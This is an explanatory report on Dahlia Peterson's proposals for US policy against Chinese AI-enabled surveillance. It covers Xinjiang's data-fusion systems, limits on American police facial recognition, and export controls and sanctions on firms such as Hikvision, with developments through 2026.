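# Dahlia Peterson's recommendations for US policy against AI-enabled authoritarian surveillance

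## What has Dahlia Peterson studied, and what problem do her recommendations address?

Dahlia Peterson is a China researcher who published proposals between 2020 and 2022 for how the United States should respond to the Chinese state's use of artificial intelligence (AI) in surveillance. Chinese police use AI to recognise faces and voices, search recordings, and pick out people they think may cause trouble later. Peterson wrote partly out of concern for the people being watched, especially the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people in the north-western region of Xinjiang. She also saw the United States as part of the problem, because American firms sold parts for the equipment, American police used some of the same tools under weak rules, and the US government had little to offer other governments that were buying Chinese systems.

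She did most of this work as a research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and later became its State Department Fellow. CSET lists both posts as past ones. Before that she had worked for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, and for the commercial service at the US embassy in Beijing. She holds degrees in economics and Chinese from Berkeley and in security studies from Georgetown. Six pieces of work carry her views on surveillance:

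- September 2020: Millward and Peterson (2020), in *China's System of Oppression in Xinjiang*, trace how mass surveillance and internment arose in the region and which companies supply them. James Millward is a historian of Xinjiang.
- October 2020: Peterson (2020), in *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State*, a CSET brief she wrote alone, surveys the national surveillance programmes and their use against COVID-19.
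- September 2021: in *How China harnesses data fusion to make sense of surveillance data*, also hers alone, she explains how the authorities join separate records.
- June 2022: in *The Case for Applying Global Magnitsky Sanctions Against Hikvision*, an opinion piece for The National Interest, she argues alone for freezing a Chinese camera giant out of the financial system.
- June 2022: Peterson and Hoffman (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*, look at the trade in these technologies and at who sets their standards. Samantha Hoffman is an analyst of Chinese state security.
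- September 2022: on a panel, Brookings' *Technology and the Security of Democratic Societies* (2022), she summarises China's methods and her own proposals.

Besides surveillance, Peterson has researched Chinese education and the AI workforce. She testified on those subjects before the USCC in February 2023, and the biography that the USCC (2023) published for the hearing lists that research first. Her latest dated item on CSET's *Surveillance* page is a Radio Free Europe interview of 22 November 2022. She appears to have made no later public statement on surveillance policy, so her positions date from 2020 to 2022.

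### Two techniques, four programmes

Facial recognition software converts the features of a face into a mathematical formula, a "faceprint", and compares it with others. Peterson and Hoffman distinguish two uses. One-to-one matching checks whether someone is the person they claim to be, as at a bank or a gym. One-to-many matching compares an unknown face with a whole database, which police need to do to find someone in a crowd. Facial analysis is a different technology that estimates traits such as age, emotion or ethnicity without identifying the person, and critics regard it as fundamentally inaccurate. Draft guidelines from China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, nonetheless called in December 2017 for systems that detect Uyghurs.

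Predictive policing uses data to forecast who may commit an offence or where one may occur. Some American cities have tried it. In China, it is the basis for two of the four programmes most important to Peterson's work.

The oldest of the four is Skynet, a network of closed-circuit cameras that the Ministry of Public Security and the industry ministry launched in 2005. It sends footage from main roads, checkpoints and other public places to command centres, and purportedly had 20 million cameras by 2018. In 2015, nine government bodies set up Sharp Eyes to extend similar coverage to the countryside, where police and cameras were scarce, and to get residents to help monitor the footage. In Linyi, the city in Shandong province where Sharp Eyes began, the local government upgraded television cable boxes so that people could view surveillance feeds at home and report crimes with the remote control.

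Police Cloud, also from 2015, uses records more than images. Provincial computing centres link a person's government ID to medical history, hotel stays, deliveries, supermarket memberships, social media names and any petitions to the government. The police apply it most heavily to seven categories of "focus personnel", including petitioners, terrorism suspects and people "undermining social stability", a phrase that can cover nearly anyone the police choose. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police data system in Xinjiang, combines records on residents and flags people for investigation. A subsidiary of a state-owned defence conglomerate built it, and Hikvision, which belongs to the same conglomerate, has helped expand it, as Peterson points out in her National Interest piece.

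### From a record to a police alert

An officer learns very little from a hotel bill or a few seconds of video. Such records become useful through "data fusion", the merging of separate datasets. In the data fusion article, Peterson treats this as the core of the surveillance system.

Surveillance in Xinjiang starts with collecting data. Cameras film the streets, and at malls and mosques people walk through "data doors", which look like airport metal detectors but scan their faces, check their ID cards and collect identifying numbers from the phones they are carrying. At checkpoints, officers plug phones into a device that downloads their contents. Authorities also collect DNA, blood types, voiceprints, and face and retina scans through compulsory medical examinations and ID applications, according to Millward and Peterson.

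The IJOP links each person's ID card to their face, blood type and height, and then tracks the movements of their card, phone and car. Sharp Eyes similarly uses "integration platforms" to match recognised faces and vehicles against public and private video and to overlay map positions on the live feed.

Algorithms then search the joined file for conduct that the authorities have declared suspicious. Such conduct includes using WhatsApp or a virtual private network, consuming "too much" electricity, having more than two children, avoiding the front door and driving a car that belongs to someone else. Nearly all of this is ordinary, lawful behaviour. The car example shows why fusion matters. A camera can capture a driver's face and number plate, but the authorities also need ownership records to tell that the car belongs to someone else.

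Finally, the platform notifies officers, who can pull the person aside at a data door, question them, and detain them. Human Rights Watch (2022) independently describes the same process and lists a phone that suddenly goes offline as one trigger. The IJOP also limits the movement of people who remain free, based on the threat level it has assigned them. Peterson does not explain in either the brief or the article how the software weighs one sign against another.

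Leaked documents give some idea of the scale. In late 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained classified Chinese papers that included four bulletins on the IJOP from June 2017. Millward and Peterson cite the bulletins' results for one week in the districts and prefectures of Kashgar, Khotan, Kizilsu and Aksu.

| What happened to the people flagged | Number | Share |
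|---|---|---|
| Sent to "educational transformation" camps | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Put under "preventive surveillance" | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Arrested as criminals | 706 | 2.9% |
| No outcome given | 5,936 | 24.3% |
| All people flagged | 24,421 | 100% |

The three outcomes that Millward and Peterson report add up to 18,485, which leaves almost a quarter of the people unaccounted for. Officers may have failed to find some of them, let them go, or still had their cases open, but Millward and Peterson do not say. For every person the police arrested as a criminal, the authorities sent about 22 to camps without trial. Nobody can work out how often the forecasts were right, because for most of these people there is not even a court verdict to compare the forecasts with. The leaked papers also do not define "terrorism" or "extremism", the threats that the platform was supposed to detect.

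### What the systems cannot do

Peterson is wary of portrayals of Chinese surveillance as all-seeing, which she blames partly on Chinese official media. State outlets have claimed that Skynet can scan China's entire population in one second with 99.8 per cent accuracy. But she cites a vice president at Megvii, a leading Chinese facial recognition company, who said that the technology could not run around the clock and would need a supercomputer to scan more than 1,000 faces at a time. Many cameras are old and had recognition software added later, which almost certainly means poorer images or slower responses. She expected deep learning, in which software learns patterns from large numbers of examples, to ease some of these problems. There is also no reliable local or national count of the cameras that can recognise faces.

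Bureaucracy is the more stubborn problem. Chinese officials complain of "information islands", databases that one office holds and others cannot use. Data moves more easily between levels of a ministry than between departments, and the officials in charge of merging it may prefer not to take the risk. When departments do combine their records, the data is often incomplete or in incompatible formats. In 2019, Beijing was still looking for a single platform to combine footage from about 200,000 cameras that belonged to different departments.

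A surveillance system that is slow, patchy and wrong can still do enormous harm if the people running it do not much mind whom they detain. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, explains that any predictive system needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If the threshold is low, the police detain harmless people, which breeds resentment, and if it is high, they miss real opponents. Better data may improve this tradeoff, but somebody still has to choose which error to accept. The week in June 2017 suggests that the authorities in Xinjiang preferred detaining harmless people to missing real opponents.

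### What the law allows

At Brookings, Peterson said that the layers of a surveillance system (devices, data networks, cloud storage and the software that analyses the data) are not unique to China. In her view, China's system differs in its nationwide reach, its heavy reliance on AI, and its technical standards, which build ethnicity recognition into the product. A difference in law underlies these, which she had described in 2020.

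In the United States, she wrote then, private companies do most of the collecting, largely to sell advertising. They are generally expected not to give the government identifiable data without a court order or other legal authority, and government agencies generally need a warrant or something similar to collect data themselves. China's Ministry of Public Security, by contrast, answers only to the top leadership of the Communist Party for its surveillance. Under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, Chinese companies cannot plausibly refuse a government request for data, wherever their users live. China's constitution claims to protect the "privacy of correspondence", but at the time the country had no comprehensive privacy law. By 2022 it also had a new Data Security Law, but Peterson and Hoffman still thought the protection weak because the exceptions for national security and law enforcement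 could be interpreted so broadly.

In 2017, the Chinese company Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras with built-in facial recognition. French law bans using facial recognition in real time, so the local authorities do not use all of the cameras' functions. This safeguard depends on a law that a new regime could remove, as Myanmar's junta did when it scrapped protections against warrantless surveillance.

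Peterson's account of American law is generous, though she also argues in the same 2020 brief that US police face too little legal accountability for their use of facial recognition. Ishan Sharma of the Federation of American Scientists, who joined her on the Brookings panel, went further and called American police surveillance a "wild west" without transparency or oversight. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticizes accounts of Chinese surveillance for often leaving out the part that Western policing doctrines played in it. These are fair criticisms of US conduct, but they do less to weaken the legal contrast, since Americans can take the police to court or press a legislature to change the rules, while a Uyghur flagged by the IJOP can do neither.

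### Changes since 2022

China has since gone further in directions Peterson had already described. *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a February 2025 report from the National Endowment for Democracy, a US-funded foundation, describes "city brains", which fuse many streams of data from across a city and which the authorities may use to stop protests before they start. Ma (2025), in *China's AI surveillance tightens control and threatens global freedom, report warns*, says that large language models such as DeepSeek, which read and write text, could also tighten control.

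Surveillance of minority languages seems to have changed most. In 2020 Millward and Peterson described software that transcribed Uyghur speech so that police could search it for words such as "Quran". By March 2026, according to an interview in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), state-funded institutions were building language models for minority languages to scan Tibetan and Uyghur text, audio and video for dissent, religious activity or cultural advocacy. The interview also mentions emotion recognition in prisons, which could in theory flag inmates for their state of mind. Facial analysis works poorly, so it may well misread inmates, who would have little means of proving the error.

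Demand for police officers may also be falling. Surveillance in Xinjiang was labour-intensive. Chen Quanguo, the regional party secretary, hired 100,000 security personnel in his first year, and officers on the ground had to act on the IJOP's alerts. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) describes drones over Chinese cities and AI-led police operations, and argues that such tools can reduce the party's dependence on human police. He doubts that they will make the population predictable, especially when officials' mistakes cause people economic or personal distress.

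## What limits does she want on facial recognition and data use in the United States?

Peterson wants Congress to limit how American police use facial recognition, but she does not want them to give it up. She treats those limits as the basis for anything the United States tells other governments about surveillance. The brief she wrote alone in 2020 puts domestic reform ahead of diplomacy and export controls. In 2022, she and Hoffman likewise put responsible use at home "first and foremost."

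### The argument from example

In 2020 Peterson argued that democracies will find it increasingly hard to criticise abusive surveillance if they fail to model a different approach. When an American diplomat complains about cameras in Xinjiang, a Chinese official can bring up Detroit, where police use of facial recognition has been controversial. In 2022 she and Hoffman put more weight on other countries' practical need for a "viable alternative model" to copy.

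In the 2020 brief, Peterson also wanted to reduce racial injustice by American companies and institutions. She complained that many democracies test facial recognition without legal oversight or public notice. That summer, IBM had left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft had paused sales of the technology to police. She praised all three but thought much more had to happen. Amazon had promised only a one-year pause, and because all three companies had acted voluntarily, they could reverse their decisions.

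Sharma (2021), in *A Strategy to Blend Domestic and Foreign Policy*, made the same connection, writing that the oppression of marginalised communities at home makes American moral claims abroad look hypocritical. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell political scientist who sat on the 2022 Brookings panel with Peterson and Sharma, made a similar case about autonomous weapons but granted that autocracies would probably not copy American restraint. Likewise, police in Xinjiang will not start asking for warrants just because police in Detroit do. The argument therefore depends on governments that are still choosing a system, and neither brief offers evidence that they look at American police practice before they buy. They may care more about price, since Chinese firms have sold equipment in Latin America at a discount or given it away.

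The point about hypocrisy is easier to defend, and American politicians now make it too. Senator Edward Markey, talking about US immigration agencies, has called biometric technology in government hands "tools of authoritarianism", according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026).

### Four rules for face searches

As a "first good step", Peterson and Hoffman suggest a federal law on police face searches. They sketch what it could contain rather than draft a bill, and they point to two earlier bills, from 2019 and 2020, that would have required warrants. Congress passed neither. Their sketch has four rules:

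- Police may not run face searches on people who are peacefully exercising their First Amendment rights, such as free speech and assembly.
- Police need a search warrant before they run a face search for a suspected criminal act.
- Where facial recognition is necessary, agencies must obtain "implicit consent" by posting clear notices in the public areas where they use it.
- The algorithms must be explainable by design, or "white box", so that people can follow how they reach a result.

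Two invented cases show how this might work. In one, a shop's camera films a man hiding a drill under his coat, and police want to compare his face with driving licence photos. In the other, a photograph shows 200 people on a march that is peaceful except for one person breaking a window, and an officer wants to identify everyone in it.

| Rule | Shoplifting video | Protest photograph |
|---|---|---|
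| No searches of peaceful protesters | Does not apply, because theft is not protected speech | Bars a search of the marchers, but does not protect the window-breaker |
| Warrant | A judge can approve the search on the strength of the video | A judge can approve a search for the window-breaker's face alone |
| Posted notice | Unclear, because the shop ran the camera | Police must put up signs if they use facial recognition on the route |
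| Explainable algorithm | The man's lawyer can ask why the software picked him | The window-breaker's lawyer can ask the same |

The protest rule is the clearest, but it depends on who counts as peaceful. If marchers block a road or stay after an order to disperse, police can call them suspects, and then only the warrant rule protects them. Congress could close this gap by excluding the minor offences typical of protests.

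Police object to warrants because they treat a match as an investigative lead, more like a tip from the public than a search of somebody's house. A warrant normally requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime, and at the lead stage detectives do not yet know whom to suspect. This is a small obstacle in the shoplifting case, where the video is good evidence of a theft and the judge only has to approve a search for the face in it. Requiring a warrant also makes it harder for an officer to look up a neighbour or a journalist. The objection is stronger when police want to identify a witness or a lost child, and the sketch has no exception for emergencies. Massachusetts compromised in its 2020 police reform law, which requires a court order for most face searches except in an emergency. To get the order, officers only have to show that the result would be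 relevant to an investigation.

Recent wrongful arrests point to a bigger gap in the four rules, which don't cover what officers may do with a match. McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that Jacksonville police made wrongful arrests after treating candidate matches as probable cause instead of as leads to check. A warrant for the search would not have fixed that. Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD* that Reno police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino matched his face, and that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project have joined his case. A warrant rule for police searches would not have applied there, because the casino produced the match.

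A federal court in Kentucky has now supplied part of the missing rule. It found that a facial recognition match alone does not give police probable cause and that a detective cannot leave that judgment to software, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-matching software. This is one court's decision, and rules differ by state. Maryland enacted a similar rule in 2024.

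Posted notice is the weakest of the four rules. Consent normally means that a person could refuse, but someone who sees the sign can refuse only by staying away. That is a nuisance for a shopper, but a protester has to give up either the protest or their anonymity, so the sign could discourage the activity that the First Amendment rule protects. Sharma also recommended posted signs, but as an easy form of transparency that would not solve every problem, which seems a better description than consent. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) denies people the right to opt out and keeps their data for 15 years, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026).

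Explainability may also be less useful than it sounds. Modern facial recognition uses deep learning to produce faceprints that people can't interpret. Software can highlight the parts of two faces that counted most towards a match, but the match may still be wrong. A man falsely accused of stealing a drill would probably find it more useful to know the other candidates, the quality of the image and the software's error rate for people like him.

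Peterson and Hoffman also ask for responsible use of predictive policing, but all four rules concern face searches. A police force could follow them all and still forecast crime from biased records, a problem Peterson and Hoffman describe.

### Error testing and blurred faces

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, tests facial recognition software from many vendors. In 2020 Peterson asked it to expand its research on false positives, which match a face to the wrong person, and false negatives, which miss the right one. She was especially concerned about errors that affect women and people of color, and she wanted the findings to inform Congress as it wrote rules for government and commercial use. According to IANS, the lawmakers behind Markey's bill cite research suggesting that algorithms could misidentify Black, Brown and Asian people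 up to 100 times as often as white men.

Even small error rates matter when the database is large. Suppose software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000. Searching a million licence photos for a thief would then turn up about ten innocent people, and if the thief has no licence, everyone the search found would be innocent. At ten times the error rate, it would turn up about 100 innocent people.

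Some people object to facial recognition even when it works, and better testing does not address their objection. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, describes the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use whether or not it is fully accurate. The protest photograph supports this view, since a perfectly accurate system would identify all 200 people in it.

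Peterson's other technical proposal addresses that worry more directly. She wants the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, to pay for work on privacy-preserving computer vision, which is image analysis designed to hide identities. The software would automatically pixelate every face in a crowd, and police would reveal a face only when they needed it to pursue a lead. In the shoplifting case, a detective would watch a blurred figure take the drill and then ask to see that one face. At Brookings, Peterson said that with this technology people would not necessarily lose a "meaningful expectation of privacy" the moment they go out. A commercial face-pixelating module for video surveillance already won certification under European privacy rules in 2017.

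But if police can reveal a face later, the system must have kept it. Peterson does not specify who would hold the key or whether police would need a warrant to use it. Giving the key to a court would be an obvious way to connect this proposal to the warrant rule. A later government could still change the arrangement, as Myanmar's junta did with the country's surveillance protections.

Blurring also hides only the face, so clothes, a phone signal or a parked car can still identify a person. Peterson warned in 2020 that combining anonymised data with other personal data can re-identify people. She cited South Korea, where the government released so much information during the pandemic that people could identify and target individuals. She suggested that democracies might prohibit such combinations of data. This is one of her better ideas because it targets the data fusion on which Chinese surveillance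 depends, but she gives it only one sentence, in a passage about exports. She also proposed government funding for clothing that confuses image systems, but such clothing could also interfere with the government's own police cameras.

### Privacy law and data transfers

In 2020 Peterson called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on the use of personal data, "one model" for other democracies. She liked that it calls for privacy by design, or building in protections from the start, and for explicit documentation of what video surveillance is for. The GDPR is a less direct model for policing, since a separate EU directive governs the data that police use to fight crime. Peterson and Hoffman also noticed that the EU had contradicted itself by calling for an end to police facial recognition in public places while planning to share millions of faces between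 national police forces through a database called Prüm II.

Their own proposal is for the United States and like-minded countries to regulate data transfers jointly. It addresses a different danger, that camera footage can reach the manufacturer, or others further down the digital supply chain, and help improve products that another government uses for repression. They want governments to identify the researchers and companies that contribute most directly to coercive surveillance, and then reduce their own exposure to them. This would do little about what an American police department does with its own data.

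Neither brief drafts a comprehensive federal privacy statute. This omission matters because, by Peterson's account, private companies do most of the data collection in the United States. A month before her 2020 brief, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had asked Congress in *The Razor's Edge* (2020) for a statute setting national requirements for how organisations collect, keep and share user data. Congress considered broad privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither.

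### Guardrails or a ban

Supporters of a ban fear that once Congress sets guardrails for face searches, police can present any search that follows them as legitimate, and a later Congress can quietly loosen them. Peterson and Hoffman themselves provide some evidence for this concern. Writing about Latin America and Southeast Asia, they say that laws authorising AI surveillance often serve as a "fig leaf" for surveillance already under way.

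Bans can be fragile too. In 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition, and Boston, Portland, Oakland and Jackson, Mississippi, followed. Within a few years, San Francisco was among the big cities turning to surveillance technology to calm public anxiety about crime, according to Coda Story. Campaigners can also combine approaches. In *Require Police to Get a Warrant to Search ALPR Data*, Schwartz and Cao (2026) write for the EFF that cities should not buy automated licence plate readers and that police should get a warrant before searching the data.

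Sharma would involve the public before the police buy anything. He worries most about mission creep, in which a system built for one purpose ends up being used for others. At Brookings he argued that people should know who is watching them and be able to hold officials to account, and that the minorities most harmed by surveillance should help design the rules. He also objected to using the most intrusive tools for the most trivial crimes. That principle might rule out a face search over a stolen drill altogether, which a warrant rule would not.

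By then about 15 US cities had passed surveillance ordinances of the kind he favours. Under these ordinances, officials have to explain what problem a tool would solve, residents discuss it before the purchase, and an independent citizen-led body later checks whether the tool met its goals. Oakland's privacy commission has built trust between citizens and police, according to FAS's *Surveillance Technology & the Global Decline in Democracy*.

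*Whose Streets Our Streets Tech Edition* describes mission creep in San Diego's use of streetlight cameras. After residents campaigned against the cameras, the mayor ordered more than 3,000 of them off, but they stayed on because of how the city supplied their power. The city council passed an ordinance in August 2022. The Tenth Amendment Center (2022), an advocacy group, reported that, under police pressure, the council exempted local officers serving on federal task forces.

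The federal government may soon make it easier for police to bypass local rules. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face. Officers might then use a tool that their own city never bought or discussed.

### The rules in 2026

Federal agents already have such a tool, Mobile Fortify, which lets them scan a person's face with a smartphone and search several government databases. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) recount in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that agents used it during a 2026 immigration operation in Minnesota, which the City of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests. Peterson and Hoffman's warrant rule might not have stopped these searches, because their example covers searches for "suspected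 criminal acts", and being in the country without permission is usually a civil violation. Congress would have to write the rule more broadly to cover them.

No single federal statute governs facial recognition. In September 2026 Markey and other Democrats reintroduced a bill that goes well beyond the four rules. IANS reports that it would stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance until Congress voted to allow it again, tie some state and local grants to similar moratoriums, keep unlawfully collected biometric data out of court, and let people sue. It still has to pass both chambers.

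Like Massachusetts and Maryland, Montana has its own law, which has required warrants for most police face searches since 2023. Federal attempts to override state AI laws may not affect such rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court. His order also called for a federal law to override state AI laws, but with an exception for how state governments buy and use AI, which should cover most rules on police.

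Britain is choosing to regulate police facial recognition rather than ban it. In November 2026, the government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes. Even then, police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. The Act's rules on searching recordings are looser, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them. Under those rules, police would need approval to look for a known suspect, but not for a first attempt to identify someone from evidence of an offence, unless their country's rules are stricter. The shoplifting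 video fits that exemption, so in that case Peterson and Hoffman would require more of American police than the Act requires of European police. Searching for everyone in the protest photograph, with no link to any offence, would break the Act.

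## What does she want done about Chinese surveillance companies and their suppliers?

Chinese police systems use American chips and hard drives. Peterson wants the US government to keep its existing restrictions on this trade, add a much harsher one against Hikvision, and tell the public whether any of them work. She bases this on human rights concerns, above all in Xinjiang, although Washington has increasingly restricted the same companies for national security reasons.

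### Four tools and one camera maker

A hypothetical Chinese company called Northlight makes cameras for the police in Xinjiang. It buys processors from an American chipmaker, sells doorbell cameras in Ohio, has a Texas pension fund among its shareholders, and takes payment in dollars from a customer in Brazil. The US government has a different tool for each of these links.

| Tool | How it works | What Northlight loses | What Northlight can still do |
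|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires a licence to supply US-controlled items to a listed organisation | The processors, if BIS refuses the licence | Buy chips elsewhere and sell in Ohio |
| US sales ban | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic devices for sale, turns the company's products down | The customers in Ohio | Buy American chips and sell in other countries |
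| Investment ban | A presidential order bars Americans from trading the company's shares | New money from the pension fund | Raise money from other investors |
| Global Magnitsky sanctions | The Treasury freezes the company's US assets and bars Americans from dealing with it | The dollar payment from Brazil, and the other three links as well | Sell in China for yuan |

An Entity List restriction still applies after goods leave the United States, so a distributor in Singapore also needs a licence to resell an American processor to a listed company. Global Magnitsky sanctions have the widest reach. The Treasury adds the target to its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, and because most international dollar payments pass through American banks, a sale from China to Brazil can fall under US law if it is paid for in dollars. Foreign banks often stop serving a sanctioned company altogether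 to avoid risk.

### The listings of 2019 and 2020

BIS first cited human rights as a reason for listing Chinese organisations in October 2019, when it added eight companies and 20 government bodies from Xinjiang, according to Millward and Peterson. The companies included Hikvision, its main rival Dahua, the facial recognition firms Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu, and the speech recognition firm iFlytek. In May 2020 BIS added eight more companies and a forensic institute that belongs to the Ministry of Public Security.

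At Brookings in 2022, Peterson called the listings "commendable" but said they did not appear to be stopping Chinese surveillance. She and Millward had already concluded in 2020 that the listings had not significantly slowed the companies' development. One reason was that the companies could replace many of the parts. Hikvision and Dahua admitted that processors would be hard to replace, but claimed they could replace most American components with little or no loss of performance. Their claim is weak evidence because both companies had a motive to reassure customers and investors. Peterson and Hoffman point out that SenseTime depends less on hardware and writes most of its own software, so it may have had less to fear from the listings.

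Outsiders also can't see the supply chains. An American processor in Northlight's latest camera may have come from old stock, a supplier with a licence or a reseller who ignored the rules. If the processor is Chinese, the listing may have forced Northlight to accept a worse part or given a Chinese chipmaker the customer it needed to improve.

By 2018, nearly 1,400 Chinese firms were competing for surveillance contracts in Xinjiang, about 1,000 of them based there. The 16 companies that BIS listed in the first two rounds were just over 1 per cent of these, although they include some of the biggest suppliers. Peterson said at Brookings that listing every company was not feasible, but she did not want BIS to stop adding companies to the list.

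Hikvision's accounts since then do not show how much the listing hurt it. Its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, so the listing did not cripple it. But its annual profit fell by more than a quarter between 2021 and 2024, and it might have grown faster with unrestricted access to American parts. Chinese local governments were also short of money in those years, which would have hurt even an unlisted camera maker.

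A listing can also work by embarrassing a company. In July 2020 BIS listed a subsidiary of Esquel, a Hong Kong shirtmaker that supplies famous brands, and the news alarmed the whole garment industry. Esquel had already left a joint venture in Xinjiang by May, which suggested to Millward and Peterson that it had recognised the danger. They were unsure whether technology companies, which rely less on brand names, would react the same way. The police in Kashgar, for example, are unlikely to drop Northlight over American disapproval.

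### Finding the companies and the parts

Most of Peterson's remedies would give BIS and exporters better information. She and Millward proposed a public repository of rights abuses in Xinjiang, which would help BIS find companies it had overlooked. A month later, in the brief she wrote alone, she expanded the idea to include abuses abroad and non-Chinese companies.

She and Millward suggested modeling the repository on California's list of harmful chemicals and the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of industrial pollution. American factories have to report their own pollution, but no law makes Northlight report its police contracts. Researchers would depend on leaks, advertising and tender notices, which the Chinese authorities can take offline. The repository would also need a standard of proof and a way for companies to dispute their entries, and neither paper provides these.

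Two of their examples suggest it could still have been useful. In 2020 they pointed to Leon Technology, which had overseen half of the "Safe City" surveillance projects in Xinjiang's capital, Ürümqi. They also mentioned Uniview, a camera maker whose president had told reporters that foreign scrutiny of bigger Chinese companies gave it an opportunity to grow. BIS listed Leon in July 2021 but did not list Uniview until December 2024.

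Millward and Peterson also wanted BIS and the State Department to work with academics and campaigners and publish what they knew about the companies' suppliers. At Brookings, Peterson added her own request for a public government report on how well the listings had worked. This is a modest request and hard to argue with. Officials could publish the number of licences granted and refused without showing smugglers which routes are still open, which may be a worry for them.

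Millward and Peterson name well-known American companies among the suppliers: Intel, Nvidia and Xilinx for chips, and Seagate and Western Digital for hard drives. At least eight Chinese police projects specified Nvidia and Intel chips for detecting Uyghurs. In her solo brief, Peterson wanted the US government to identify such suppliers and press each one to check its customers more carefully, an approach borrowed from efforts against human trafficking and financial crime. Just as a bank has to ask where a customer's money comes from, a chipmaker would ask its distributors which camera makers they supply and which police forces buy the cameras.

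These checks would be difficult for a cheap general-purpose chip that passes through several resellers, but they should be easier for hard drives designed for surveillance video. The State Department published thorough guidance on such exports in 2020, but Peterson and Hoffman complained that it was not binding and that commercial interests were hard to resist.

Newer findings suggest that hardware is only part of the problem. An Associated Press investigation in September 2025, based partly on leaked documents, found that American companies had done much to design and build China's surveillance system, and that IBM had worked with a Chinese defence contractor on a national policing project in 2009. Customer checks might have stopped some of that work, but they can do little now because Chinese engineers have the designs.

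In July 2024, BIS proposed rules that would avoid the need to name every company. Exporters would need a licence for facial recognition systems designed to scan crowds, and for many other goods supplied to police and security services in China and some other countries, whether or not BIS had listed the buyer. This would help with the 1,400 firms, though a chip could still reach an unlisted camera maker if the exporter did not know where the cameras were going. BIS does not appear to have finalised the rules.

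Peterson also wanted American export guidance to fit with the European approach, which aimed to restrict surveillance exports on human rights grounds as well as military ones. If only the United States refuses a licence, Northlight can try a supplier in Germany. In 2021, the EU adopted rules that can require a licence when an exporter knows that surveillance technology may be used for internal repression.

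Peterson and Hoffman also made a smaller suggestion, that NIST could exclude companies from its voluntary tests if their technology is used to abuse human rights. A good result is useful advertising, which Northlight would lose. The United States would also lose an independent measure of how good Chinese software has become.

### The American market and American shareholders

Millward and Peterson asked Congress to ban all US sales by Chinese surveillance companies, going beyond the existing ban on federal agencies using Hikvision or Dahua equipment. They argued that losing a large market would leave the companies with less profit to spend on research, which would slow their search for replacements for American parts.

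The United States has come closer to adopting this proposal than any of the others. Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act in 2021, and in November 2022 the FCC stopped approving new telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from a group of Chinese manufacturers. The FCC announced a wider import ban on 26 June 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). Deng (2026) reports in *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech to cover* that the wider ban also covers older equipment.

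Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has also been able to reject a device because of the parts inside it. It first used this power against a dashboard camera and a video transmitter with chips from a Huawei subsidiary, according to *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026). Hikvision's challenge to the FCC's 2025 rules is pending in a federal appeals court, according to an FCC (2026) notice.

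Hikvision has confirmed that it will stop supplying cameras to the US market, according to Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026), although it is "not necessarily leaving" the country's security industry.

The argument about research money looks weak today. Hikvision has said its US business makes up less than 3 per cent of its overseas revenue and less than 1 per cent of its total revenue, according to GMT8 Press' *U.S. Conducts Broad Removal of Millions of Chinese Electronic Products*. The share may have been higher before the restrictions began, but a company can still fund research after losing 1 per cent of its sales.

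The governments imposing these bans also give different reasons from hers. In August 2026, two distributors agreed to stop selling Hikvision and Dahua products in Nebraska. The state cited the companies' ties to the Chinese Communist Party and the risk that outsiders could break into the cameras, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI* (2026). Canada cited national security in ordering Hikvision to close its operations there, according to WiFi HiFi's *Hikvision Ordered to Close Canadian Operations*. Hikvision replied that the decision appeared to be driven by its parent company's country of origin, SecurityWeek reports.

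A homeowner in Ohio has good reason to worry about hackers, but a ban based on hacking and Chinese ownership gives Northlight no reason to leave Xinjiang, because leaving would not get it out of the ban.

Peterson also criticized how the investment ban worked. Americans had until 3 June 2022 to sell their Hikvision shares. The Treasury then explained that investors could take no further action after the one-year window closed. At Brookings, Peterson called this "very odd", because anyone who hadn't sold would have to keep their shares. The Texas pension fund would remain a part-owner of Northlight, even though the policy was meant to get American money out of the company.

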